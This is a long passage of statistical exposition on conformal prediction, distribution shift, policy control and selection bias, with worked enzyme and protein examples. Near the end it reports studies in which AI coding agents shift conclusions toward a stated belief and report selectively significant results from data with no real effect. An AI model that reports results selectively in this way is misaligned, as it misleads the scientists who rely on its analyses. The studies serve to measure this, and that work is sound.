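In practice the chemist doesn't know the density ratio, but she can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no new measurements. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.75 gives a weight of 3.

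On the airfoil data, this raised coverage under the shift from 82.2 per cent to 90.8 per cent with the true weights, and to 91.0 per cent with weights estimated by either of two kinds of classifier. But the test was favourable, because the data had only five input variables and the artificial shift had exactly the mathematical form that one of the classifiers, logistic regression, assumes. With molecules or protein sequences, old and new cases can differ in many more dimensions, which makes the ratio much harder to estimate.

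The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes assigned an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99 to keep the calculation finite. This is a reasonable fix, but it can hide a warning that the old data contain nothing comparable to the input, in which case an unbounded interval would be the right answer.

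Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the nine enzymes, six with weight 1 and three with weight 3, this gives (6 × 1 + 3 × 3)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 3²) = 225/33, so they are worth about 6.8 equally weighted ones. On the airfoil data, the smaller effective sample size fully explained why coverage varied more from split to split after weighting.

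*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a similar correction works for label shift, where the share of each outcome changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Neither correction would fit the AstraZeneca data exactly, because both kinds of change occurred at once.

Density weights don't correct for concept shift. In the earlier example, where a new test solution lowers every melting temperature by 4 °C, every weight remains 1 and the margin remains 4 °C. If the errors previously followed a normal distribution centred on zero, coverage would fall from 90 to about 50 per cent.

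The weights also assume that the shift does not depend on the calibration data. An agent that uses its results to choose the next enzymes breaks this assumption. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) treats this case as feedback covariate shift.

### Bounding the lost coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how much coverage can be lost under any kind of shift, even when the density ratio is unknown or the relation itself may have changed. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

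The proof imagines swapping the new case with one of the calibration cases. If the swap hardly changes the distribution of the whole data set, the new score behaves much like that calibration score, and the rank argument nearly holds. For independent cases, the result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. The weights should be higher for cases that the user trusts more, such as recent ones.

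Suppose the chemist has 19 calibration enzymes and α = 0.1. Ten are recent, at a distance of 0.02 from the new case, and nine are old, at a distance of 0.3. With equal weights, coverage could fall below 90 per cent by as much as 2 × (10 × 0.02 + 9 × 0.3)/20 = 0.29, so only 61 per cent is guaranteed. If she gives the old enzymes zero weight, the loss is at most 2 × 0.2/11, or about 0.04, and the guaranteed coverage rises to 86 per cent. But her threshold is then the largest of only ten errors, so the interval will probably be wider. Giving every case zero weight would lose no coverage, but the interval would be infinite.

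These are worst cases, and the actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. A tighter form of the bound compares the distributions of the model's errors instead of the distributions of the full data. If enzymes start arriving from a new supplier but the distribution of the model's errors stays the same, coverage doesn't fall, even if the two suppliers' samples are easy to tell apart.

The chemist usually doesn't know the distances, so she can't calculate the bound for her own data. Barber and colleagues point out that she can still choose sensible weights with only a rough idea of the shift. For gradual drift, they multiply the weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step back in time. If the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data, the bound gives no guarantee of coverage, and they note that no other method could give one without further assumptions.

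The bound on the loss also shrinks slowly after a sudden change. If the change happened k cases ago and nothing has changed since, the bound is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

### Coverage when the relation changes

Barber and colleagues tested their weighted version of conformal prediction, which counts recent errors more heavily, on simulated data in which the coefficients of a linear law changed (a concept shift). With a 90 per cent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5 per cent of outcomes when the coefficients changed abruptly and 83.8 per cent when they drifted. The weighted version covered 88.4 and 88.8 per cent.

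Fitting the model itself mainly to recent data worked even better. Coverage reached about 91 per cent in both cases, and after the abrupt changes the average interval was 4.1 units wide instead of 6.8. Recent labelled examples can help with concept shift where density weights can't, because they reflect the new relationship between inputs and labels.

They found much the same with real data on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years in the 1990s. The ordinary method covered 85.2 per cent of outcomes, and the method with recency weights covered 89.0. Shuffling the data into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9 per cent. This shows that the order of the data caused the loss. Coverage also varied over the period. It was poor for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were noisier, and later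 recovered.

A shift between places can reduce coverage more than a shift over time. In a third test, the researchers used the 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in each of the other 1,957, as a forecaster might on election night. Ordinary conformal prediction with a linear model covered the true change in only 74.3 per cent of those counties.

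None of these tests involved a naturally occurring shift in a laboratory science, so they are an uncertain guide to how much coverage a chemist would lose. She can measure the loss at 60 °C by counting how often the 90 per cent intervals miss on the same hold-out she used to test the model. With 90 per cent coverage, she would expect about 6 misses among 60 test enzymes, with a standard deviation of 2.3 if the misses are independent. If she finds 15, the intervals are clearly too narrow at 60 °C, and she has no reason to trust them at 70 °C.

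### Sets of answers from a language model

Conformal prediction can also guarantee coverage for a language model's answers. One method samples many answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does, and ranks them by frequency. The prediction set contains the most frequent answers, down to a cut-off chosen using questions with known answers. If the model splits its answers between "more stable" and "no effect", the set may have to include both.

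In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use such sets to decide how many attempts a model should make at each question during training. To test what happens when the questions change, they trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, with a target of 88 per cent. They then applied the same threshold to harder mathematics and to GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

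| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Lower bound on coverage (%) | Measured coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.29 | 58.5 | 70.4 |

Fayyazi and colleagues call the thresholds robust because measured coverage stayed above the lower bound. That is generous, because the prediction sets missed the right answer to almost 30 per cent of the science questions, compared with the 12 per cent implied by the 88 per cent target.

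The lower bound is also weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated the distances from a few features, such as how often the model solved the questions and how much its answers varied in length. Two sets of questions can differ in ways these features don't capture, so the true distance may be larger and the true bound lower. Measuring how often the model solves the new questions also requires their answers, and anyone who has those could recalibrate instead.

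The 70.4 per cent figure also needs an independent check. When the researchers instead trained and calibrated the model on GPQA-Diamond, their procedure set a target of only 44 per cent. By their formula, this means the model found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on only about 49 per cent of the calibration questions. A set of the model's answers can't include a right answer it never gave, so it is hard to see how a model trained on school mathematics could reach 70 per cent on the same benchmark. The general pattern of coverage falling as questions become less familiar is much more believable than the exact figure.

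### Filtering a model's claims

A research agent's report contains many claims, so a set of alternative answers doesn't always suit its reader. Conformal filtering instead deletes the less certain claims until the rest are all true with a chosen probability.

To calibrate the filter, an expert grades every claim in some past reports. Each report's score is the highest confidence the system gave to any false claim in it, or zero if there were none. Suppose the chemist has 19 graded reports and wants 90 per cent reliability. She takes the 18th smallest score, say 0.80, and then keeps only claims with a confidence above 0.80 in new reports. By the same rank argument as before, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the next report's score is 0.80 or less, in which case the filter removes all its false claims.

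If the next report makes five claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first two and deletes the other three, which may well have been true. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how well the system's confidence separates true claims from false ones. If the system often gives false claims a confidence of 0.97, the filter will delete nearly everything, and an empty report counts as a success because it contains no errors.

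*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses this problem, as well as the concern that a filter could be reliable on average but unreliable for particular topics. Its methods improve the confidence scores and can weaken the guarantee for some answers to keep more of the text.

A filter calibrated on well-studied enzymes has no coverage guarantee for a new family, where the agent may be just as confident but wrong more often. The density-ratio correction would require enough graded reports on similar enzymes, and an expert can't grade a claim about an enzyme's stability until somebody measures it. So for new findings, the filter is most trustworthy on claims that people can check soon, such as whether the agent's code computed what the report describes.

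## Keeping the guarantee when the system chooses its own experiments

Density weights don't guarantee coverage when a system uses its past results to choose its next experiments. Suppose a protein engineer measures how brightly some proteins fluoresce, trains a model on the results and then makes the sequences the model rates highest. If her measurements had come out differently, she would have had a different model and made different sequences.

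*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. It is a covariate shift because a protein's sequence still determines its brightness in the same way, but past data now influence which sequences are chosen next.

### Weights that depend on the data

Under ordinary covariate shift, a past case's weight is the probability of choosing its input now, divided by the probability of choosing it when the data were collected. Fannjiang and colleagues calculate the first probability differently. For each past case, they replace that case in the data with the new one and work out how likely the system would then have been to choose the removed input. The new case's outcome is unknown, so they repeat the calculation for every candidate outcome. The prediction set contains the candidates whose error isn't unusually large under the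 resulting weights.

Suppose a chemist's data come equally from two enzyme families, A and B. She takes her next enzyme from the family with the higher average melting temperature with probability 0.8, and from the other with probability 0.2. Her A enzymes melted at 60 and 62 °C, and her B enzymes at 61 and 58 °C. The averages are 61 °C for A and 59.5 °C for B, so A has probability 0.8, and her next enzyme does come from A. The ordinary weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each A enzyme and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each B enzyme.

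Now she considers whether the new enzyme might melt at 55 °C. If that result had been in her data in place of the 62 °C result, the average for A would have been 57.5 °C and she would have favoured B. The weight of the enzyme that melted at 62 °C therefore drops from 1.6 to 0.4. The weight of the B enzyme that melted at 58 °C rises from 0.4 to 1.6, because without it B's average would have been 61 °C and A's 59 °C. If she considers 65 °C instead, she would have favoured A whichever enzyme the new one replaced, so all the weights stay at their ordinary values.

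The resulting sets have guaranteed coverage for any prediction model, provided that every input the system might choose could also have appeared in the original data. The exact weights are rarely known under natural shifts, but designers often know them here because they chose the procedure that proposes new sequences, and laboratories often create the training sequences by making random changes with known probabilities.

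This method can take a lot of computation. With 96 measured proteins and 100 candidate values for the new protein's brightness, a direct calculation would train 97 × 100 = 9,700 models. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, needs only 97 because each prediction changes linearly with the candidate value. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the extra computation by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating on another. Her designs then don't depend on the calibration data, so the ordinary weights are valid.

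### Results on designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins, which cover every combination of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another group had already measured them all, so the researchers could simulate a design project by looking up the brightness of any sequence the model chose.

In each trial, they fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then drew a new sequence with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). λ controls how strongly the draw favours sequences with high predicted brightness. A sequence with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one at 0.5 when λ is 2, and 403 times as likely when λ is 6.

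The target was 90 per cent coverage. Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4 per cent, so the intervals were barely wider than they had to be. But at λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training sequences, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. Such an interval is valid but useless for choosing between designs, though it does show that the model has too little data about the sequences it rates highly.

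The intervals also gave a reason to stop increasing λ that the predictions alone did not. For red fluorescence, the designs' predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the intervals widened so fast that fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parents.

A second experiment used several million variants of a viral shell that gene therapies use to deliver DNA. The researchers had enough data to calibrate on 10,000 separate sequences. Coverage was very close to 90 per cent at every setting, but at the boldest setting more than 17 per cent of the designs received an unbounded interval.

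They also tried the ordinary weights on the fluorescent proteins. These weights have no guarantee when the designs depend on the calibration data, and often gave wider intervals than necessary. The difference shrank with more training data or a smaller λ, because a single measurement then had less influence on the next choice. An engineer with several hundred measurements and a cautious design procedure could reasonably use the ordinary weights as an approximation that takes less computation.

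### Many rounds of choices

Both experiments simulate a single round of design, whereas a research agent might run twenty, each depending on all the earlier results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the method to such sequences. Its proof starts from the unordered set of all cases, including the new one. Each case's weight is the probability that it came last.

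If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have come last, and the result is ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose instead that an agent first tests an enzyme from family A or B with equal probability. If the enzyme passes, the agent picks the next one from the same family with probability 0.9, and if it fails, the agent switches families with probability 0.9. The two cases are an A enzyme that passed and a B enzyme that failed.

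The A enzyme came first only if the agent chose A (0.5) and then switched despite the pass (0.1), which gives 0.05. The B enzyme came first only if the agent chose B (0.5) and then switched after the failure (0.9), which gives 0.45. The A enzyme therefore came last with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The agent can calculate this knowing only how it makes its own choices, because the unknown chances that A enzymes pass and B enzymes fail multiply the probabilities of both orders equally and cancel out.

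With 20 cases there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so any practical version for many rounds has to approximate the weights.

Another problem arises when the system uses the intervals to decide how boldly to explore. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that the earlier methods give valid intervals for a fixed way of choosing actions. If the engineer computes intervals for several values of λ and then picks the λ whose intervals look best, her choice depends on the calibration data in a way the weights don't account for, and she loses the guarantee. Their method includes the choice of λ in the calibration.

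### Conformal risk control

The method builds on conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. Conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the truth, and conformal risk control extends this to the average of any bounded loss that cannot rise as the user makes a setting more cautious. For example, a system might list a drug's possible side effects, and the loss could be the share of true side effects missing from the list. Lowering the probability a side effect needs to be listed can only add to the list, so the loss cannot rise.

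The user picks the least cautious setting λ (here a general control setting) for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration case i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the risk limit. Including B allows for the worst result on the new case. With 99 calibration drugs, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9.

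Some useful losses can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose a report contains one false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true claims with confidences 0.8 and 0.7. A filter that keeps claims above 0.65 keeps all three, so a third of the remaining claims are false. Raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps only the false claim, so the share of false claims rises to 100 per cent.

Prinster and colleagues adapt risk control to such losses by starting from the most cautious setting and stopping before the first one that breaks the limit. They tested this version on nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into claims, and a filter deleted low-confidence claims. The average share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every limit they tried, from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two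 existing methods.

This filter removes fewer claims than one that tries to remove every false claim, so a reader keeps more of each answer but has to accept some errors. One weakness of the test is that GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers partly written by language models. The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter drops a claim, so the experiment is better evidence for this use than the theorem is.

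### Conformal Policy Control

A policy assigns each possible action a probability, which may depend on the context. When a model designs proteins, the context might be a sequence to improve and the action a new version of it. Conformal Policy Control starts with a safe policy π₀, whose violation rate the user already accepts, and an optimised policy πₜ, which should get better results but whose violation rate might be too high. It finds a compromise between them that keeps the average loss near the user's limit.

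The compromise limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the safe policy. For each action, the method takes the smaller of πₜ and β times π₀, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π^(β)(a | x) ∝ min(πₜ(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

Suppose a model chooses between three mutations of an enzyme, and cells can't produce the enzyme if it has the third. The safe policy gives the mutations probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the optimised policy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At β = 1, the smaller of the two probabilities for each mutation is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the compromise policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which has a 20 per cent risk of proposing an enzyme that cells can't make.

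| β | First mutation | Second mutation | Third mutation (the risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less (safe policy) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 or more (optimised policy) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a risk limit of 0.2, the right choice would be β = 1. This calculation uses the true risk of each action and leaves out the finite-sample correction. In practice the user has only data collected under the safe policy and any later policies, and has to reweight it.

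### Calibrating from cautious to bold

The method weights each past action by its probability under the compromise policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. It then adds one imaginary action with the largest weight the next action could have and the worst possible loss. It raises β step by step while the weighted average loss stays within the limit.

Suppose the record contains 100 actions from the safe policy, with 50 choices of the first mutation, 40 of the second and 10 of the third. At β = 1, each choice of these mutations has a weight of 0.4, 1.5 and 2 respectively, so the 100 actions have a total weight of 100. The ten violations have a total weight of 20. With the imaginary action, the estimated risk is (20 + 2)/(100 + 2), or about 0.216, which is over the limit, so the search stops earlier, at β = 0.91, where the true risk is 0.185. With 1,000 past actions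 in the same proportions it would reach β = 0.99, and with only ten it would stop at β = 0.25, close to the safe policy.

The search must start from the cautious end because risk doesn't always rise steadily with β. If the second mutation were the one that cells can't produce, the risk would be 0.4 under the safe policy, 0.6 at β = 1 and 0.3 under the optimised policy. With a limit of 0.5, the search would stop at about β = 0.33 (again without the correction) and never reach the optimised policy, even though that policy is bolder and safer. But a search that could skip ahead to any policy with a low estimated risk would tend to pick policies whose estimates were low by luck.

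### Sampling from the compromise policy

For three actions, anyone can calculate the rescaled probabilities. A sequence of 32 letters from an alphabet of 32 has about 10⁴⁸ possible versions, far too many to add up. The system can instead use rejection sampling, in which it draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

min(1, β π₀ / πₜ)

At β = 1, the system always keeps the first two mutations in the example but the third only one time in six. It accepts half of all proposals, and the accepted ones follow the distribution (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of those proposals is more efficient than drawing from the optimised one. At β = 0.25, the system would keep 90 per cent of proposals from the safe policy but only 22.5 per cent of those from the optimised one.

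A laboratory can change the risk limit without retraining either model. For example, it could use a limit of 5 per cent for expensive experiments and 30 per cent for cheap ones.

### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss on the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. This term is needed because β depends on the same data that the method uses to estimate the risk.

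In the example with 100 past actions, replacing one harmless choice of the first mutation with a violation lowers β from 0.91 to 0.83, a change of about 10 per cent. If ε were that large, a limit of 0.2 would guarantee only that the average risk is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With 1,000 past actions, the same replacement changes β by about 1 per cent, and the bound falls to about 0.21. Most replacements would change β less, so these figures are pessimistic, but a user with little data still shouldn't treat the limit as exact.

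The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β, which the clipping rule ensures. If β doubles, no action's probability can more than double or fall by more than half. Risk control for general losses requires the loss itself to be smooth. Requiring a smooth policy instead is an advantage because the user can choose how quickly the policy changes but can't control how the world responds to an action.

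However, the guarantee assumes exact weights, and computing them requires summing over every order in which the past actions could have occurred. The experiments instead use an approximation that treats all past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and an estimate of the largest possible weight based on a sample. They therefore test a practical version of the method that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

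### Tests of policy control

In the active-learning test, a model chose which records to add to its training data. The three data sets covered robot-arm movements, medical spending and the airfoil noise readings that Tibshirani and colleagues had used. The model started with 48 records and chose ten more, preferring those where its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to count as violations, so this preference led the model towards violations.

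With a risk limit of 0.2, Conformal Policy Control kept the violation rate at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, partly because the researchers gave the forbidden records noisier labels. The same improvement would occur in a real laboratory if risky experiments there also tended to give poor data, for example because the enzyme falls apart before it can be measured.

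The most demanding test was sequence design, where some combinations of neighbouring letters were forbidden. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to sequences and learned from the results. Without control, the share of forbidden sequences quickly rose above 80 per cent. Conformal Policy Control limited that share while the sequences continued to improve, and some controlled runs slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one because they wasted fewer evaluations.

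The runs that did better had risk limits above 0.6, so more than half of their proposals could still be forbidden. Such limits are sensible when a failure only wastes a test, but not when it could injure someone. The task was also synthetic, with a scoring formula built to resemble protein design, and the language model had only 14 million parameters. The method's success in such a huge space of actions is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with a large model and a real assay.

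Another test compared Conformal Policy Control with standard constrained optimisation on a two-dimensional artificial problem. With a risk limit of 0.4, Conformal Policy Control stayed well below the limit and found solutions that were as good or slightly better. The standard method exceeded 0.4 at all three settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses. This supports the main practical argument for Conformal Policy Control, that a user can set a risk limit directly instead of adjusting other settings until the risk seems acceptable.

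### Could a research agent use it?

The user first needs an acceptable starting policy, which doesn't have to be good at the task. A laboratory's existing procedure would do if its failure rate is tolerable. But the starting policy also limits what the system can explore, because the method can make rare experiments more common but can't introduce a kind that the starting policy never proposes. If the starting policy never proposes an experiment at 70 °C, the compromise policy never will either, because β times zero is zero. If it proposes one 70 °C experiment in 10,000, then at β = 10, with half the optimised policy's proposals accepted, the compromise policy's rate can be at most one in 500.

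The system must also be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. This is straightforward for a protein generator that the laboratory runs itself, but harder for an agent such as Claude Code, because the user can't see the probability of a whole research plan and the agent could describe the same plan in thousands of ways. One solution might be to control only a simpler final step, such as choosing one experiment from a fixed list with explicit probabilities.

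Calibration requires someone to measure the loss for past actions. A lab can tell within days whether cells produced an enzyme, but a harm that takes ten years to appear can't help calibrate next week's experiments.

The guarantee holds only on average, like the coverage of a prediction interval, so a user who needs it to hold within every enzyme family should calibrate separately for each one.

Finally, the distribution of contexts and the risk of each action have to stay the same. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the environment reacts to the policy. Pedestrians behave differently when a self-driving car accelerates harder, so data from the old driving policy don't describe their responses to the new one.

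They limit how much the policy changes at each update and widen the safety margin to allow for the reaction. Suppose pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted paths often enough under the current policy, and the planned update could shift their paths by at most another 0.2 metres. The car then plans with a margin of 1.4 metres, collects new data and recalibrates. This requires a safe starting margin and a known limit on how strongly people react. Enzymes don't react to a chemist's plans, but the experts who grade an agent's reports might react to the agent, for instance by reading less carefully once its reports look more polished.

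### Adjusting the margin after each result

A user who can't model the shift can still learn from each new result. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the error margin after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the system uses to set its current interval, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each success raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

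Adding up the updates over T predictions shows that the actual miss rate exceeds the target by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). The rate αₜ can never fall more than one step below zero, because at zero the interval includes every possible outcome and can't miss. If it starts at 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions can exceed 10 per cent by at most 1.1 percentage points, however the data change, but over 100 predictions the excess could be almost 11 points.

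This rule suits a weather forecaster, who gets a result every few hours, better than a chemist who waits a month for each one. If a sudden change made every interval miss, the rule could take 12 misses, or a year of the chemist's work, to reach an unbounded interval. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. The guarantee also applies to the long-run average, so it allows many misses in a row if enough successes follow. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar point about AdaptNC, a newer adaptive method, and use bounds on each shift to get a guarantee for teams of robots after every update.

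### Raising an alarm

Adaptive conformal inference widens the intervals without signalling that anything has changed, whereas a conformal martingale raises an alarm. The martingale tracks the winnings of a gambler who bets that the cases aren't exchangeable, at odds that would be fair if they were.

Each new prediction error is ranked among all the errors so far. If the cases are exchangeable, the error has a 10 per cent chance of being in the largest tenth. The gambler starts with $1 and always bets a tenth of the money on that outcome. A win multiplies the money by 1.9 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. Under exchangeability, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the money ever reaches $100. The chemist can therefore check after every result and treat $100 as an alarm.

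In the earlier example, a new test solution lowered every melting temperature by 4 °C, and about half of the errors then exceeded the old 90 per cent threshold, so about half of the bets would win. Given a long record of earlier errors, the gambler's money would typically grow from $1 to $100 in about 17 results. If the gambler had first lost money on 100 ordinary results, it would take about 29 results.

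An alarm is strong evidence that the cases are no longer exchangeable and, with this bet, that large errors have become more common. It doesn't identify the cause, which might be a change in the test solution, a drifting thermometer, or new enzymes that are harder to predict. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because this gambler would miss a shift that leaves the largest errors as common as before and can't bet on predictions that nobody checks.

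When a system chooses its own experiments, its choices break exchangeability and can set off the alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han, Liu and Saria, 2025) addresses this by weighting the ranks for shifts in the inputs. If the weights are right, an alarm means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the inputs have moved too far from the earlier data for weighting to correct. A second martingale that ranks only how unusual the inputs are can help separate these explanations. If it raises no alarm while the errors do, a changed relation is more likely, though an unrecorded input could also be the cause.

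Prinster and colleagues recommend using conformal martingales to detect when the contexts have shifted too far for policy control to rely on its old calibration. After an alarm, the system could return to its safe policy while the chemist investigates, although a changed relation may have made that policy riskier too. She could start by remeasuring a few of her original calibration enzymes. If they now melt 4 °C lower, the assay has changed and the old calibration data need correcting. If they melt at the same temperatures, the problem probably lies with the new enzymes, and she needs calibration data that include them.

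## Correcting for choice among many candidates and analyses

When a research system searches many candidates, or tries many analyses, and reports whichever looks best, its findings can fail on new data even if the enzymes and the assay haven't changed. This selection overstates the winner's value and also picks out apparent effects that don't exist.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a chemist estimates how much each of 100 mutations changes an enzyme's melting temperature. None of them has any effect, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 °C on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. The lucky readings in ARIA's alloy task are an example. If the chemist measures the mutation with the highest estimate again, the new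 estimate has a fresh error and averages zero.

Real candidates differ from one another, so suppose instead that the true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The highest estimate then averages 3.55 °C, and the true effect of that mutation averages 1.77 °C. Picking the highest is still the best choice, but the estimate is twice as large as it should be. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior:

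shrunken estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the error. In the example, the estimate shrinks by half, from 3.55 to 1.77 °C, which is right on average.

Shrinking the estimates can also change which candidate ranks first. An estimate of 3 °C for one mutation, with an error of 1 °C, shrinks to 1.5 °C, but an estimate of 4 °C for another, with an error of 2 °C, shrinks to 0.8 °C.

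The correction is wrong if the prior is wrong. Suppose mutations lower the melting temperature by 2 °C on average, but the chemist still shrinks her estimates towards zero. Her highest estimate averages 1.55 °C, which she shrinks to 0.77 °C. The true effect of that mutation averages −0.23 °C, so she expects an improvement from a mutation that, on average, makes the enzyme slightly worse.

She can estimate the prior from the data. The average of the 100 estimates gives m, and their variance minus the error variance gives τ². She has to know how large the errors are to do this, which is difficult when the estimates come from a model working outside its training range. For example, the straight line's prediction at x = −3 was off by 12, and shrinkage based on the training error would hardly have changed it.

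### The look-elsewhere effect

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If the chemist runs 100 independent tests of true null hypotheses at this level, she gets five false findings on average and has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one. Physicists call this increased chance of a false finding the look-elsewhere effect. If five of the tests give false findings and she repeats them on new data, there is a 77 per cent chance that none is significant again.

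The same luck can cause both problems. A reading of 2.5 °C would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.006 if the chemist had tested only that mutation. Someone who sees the highest reading but not the other 99 would think the evidence was strong.

The search can also be over different analyses of a single question, since an analyst has to decide which cases to exclude and what to control for. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called these choices a garden of forking paths. They pointed out that the problem can arise even when an analyst runs only one analysis, if different data would have led them to choose another.

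### Agents on forking paths

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions contained a short statement of belief on one side of the dispute and a request to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

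Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report different conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the average gap between their estimates was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views. When the researchers removed any real relation by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, a gap of 0.008 remained.

The gap was close to zero in the first round. It widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose their final model. For example, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate and responded in ways that are each defensible alone. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

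An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. In 31 of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers found none either. These rates are slightly too high, because another AI agent had already checked the analyses and corrected some of their statistics, and the reviewers read summaries instead of code. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. But the AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between the two sides, so bad analysis on one side is unlikely to explain the gap.

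Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave more direct orders, telling one agent to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression in an American health survey, and another to find no link. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. However, the results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale for each unit of vitamin D. The second agent's analysis differed mainly in being less precise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.0050 to 0.0060, includes the first agent's estimate.

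*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) finds that newer models appear to resist steering by personas but still report results selectively. The researchers gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 per cent. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5 per cent of the time. An analyst would have to report the best of about 15 independent tests to match Opus 5.5's rate, and about 41 to match Sol's. The request invites selection, but a busy scientist might type something similar.

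### Selective reporting in AI scientist systems

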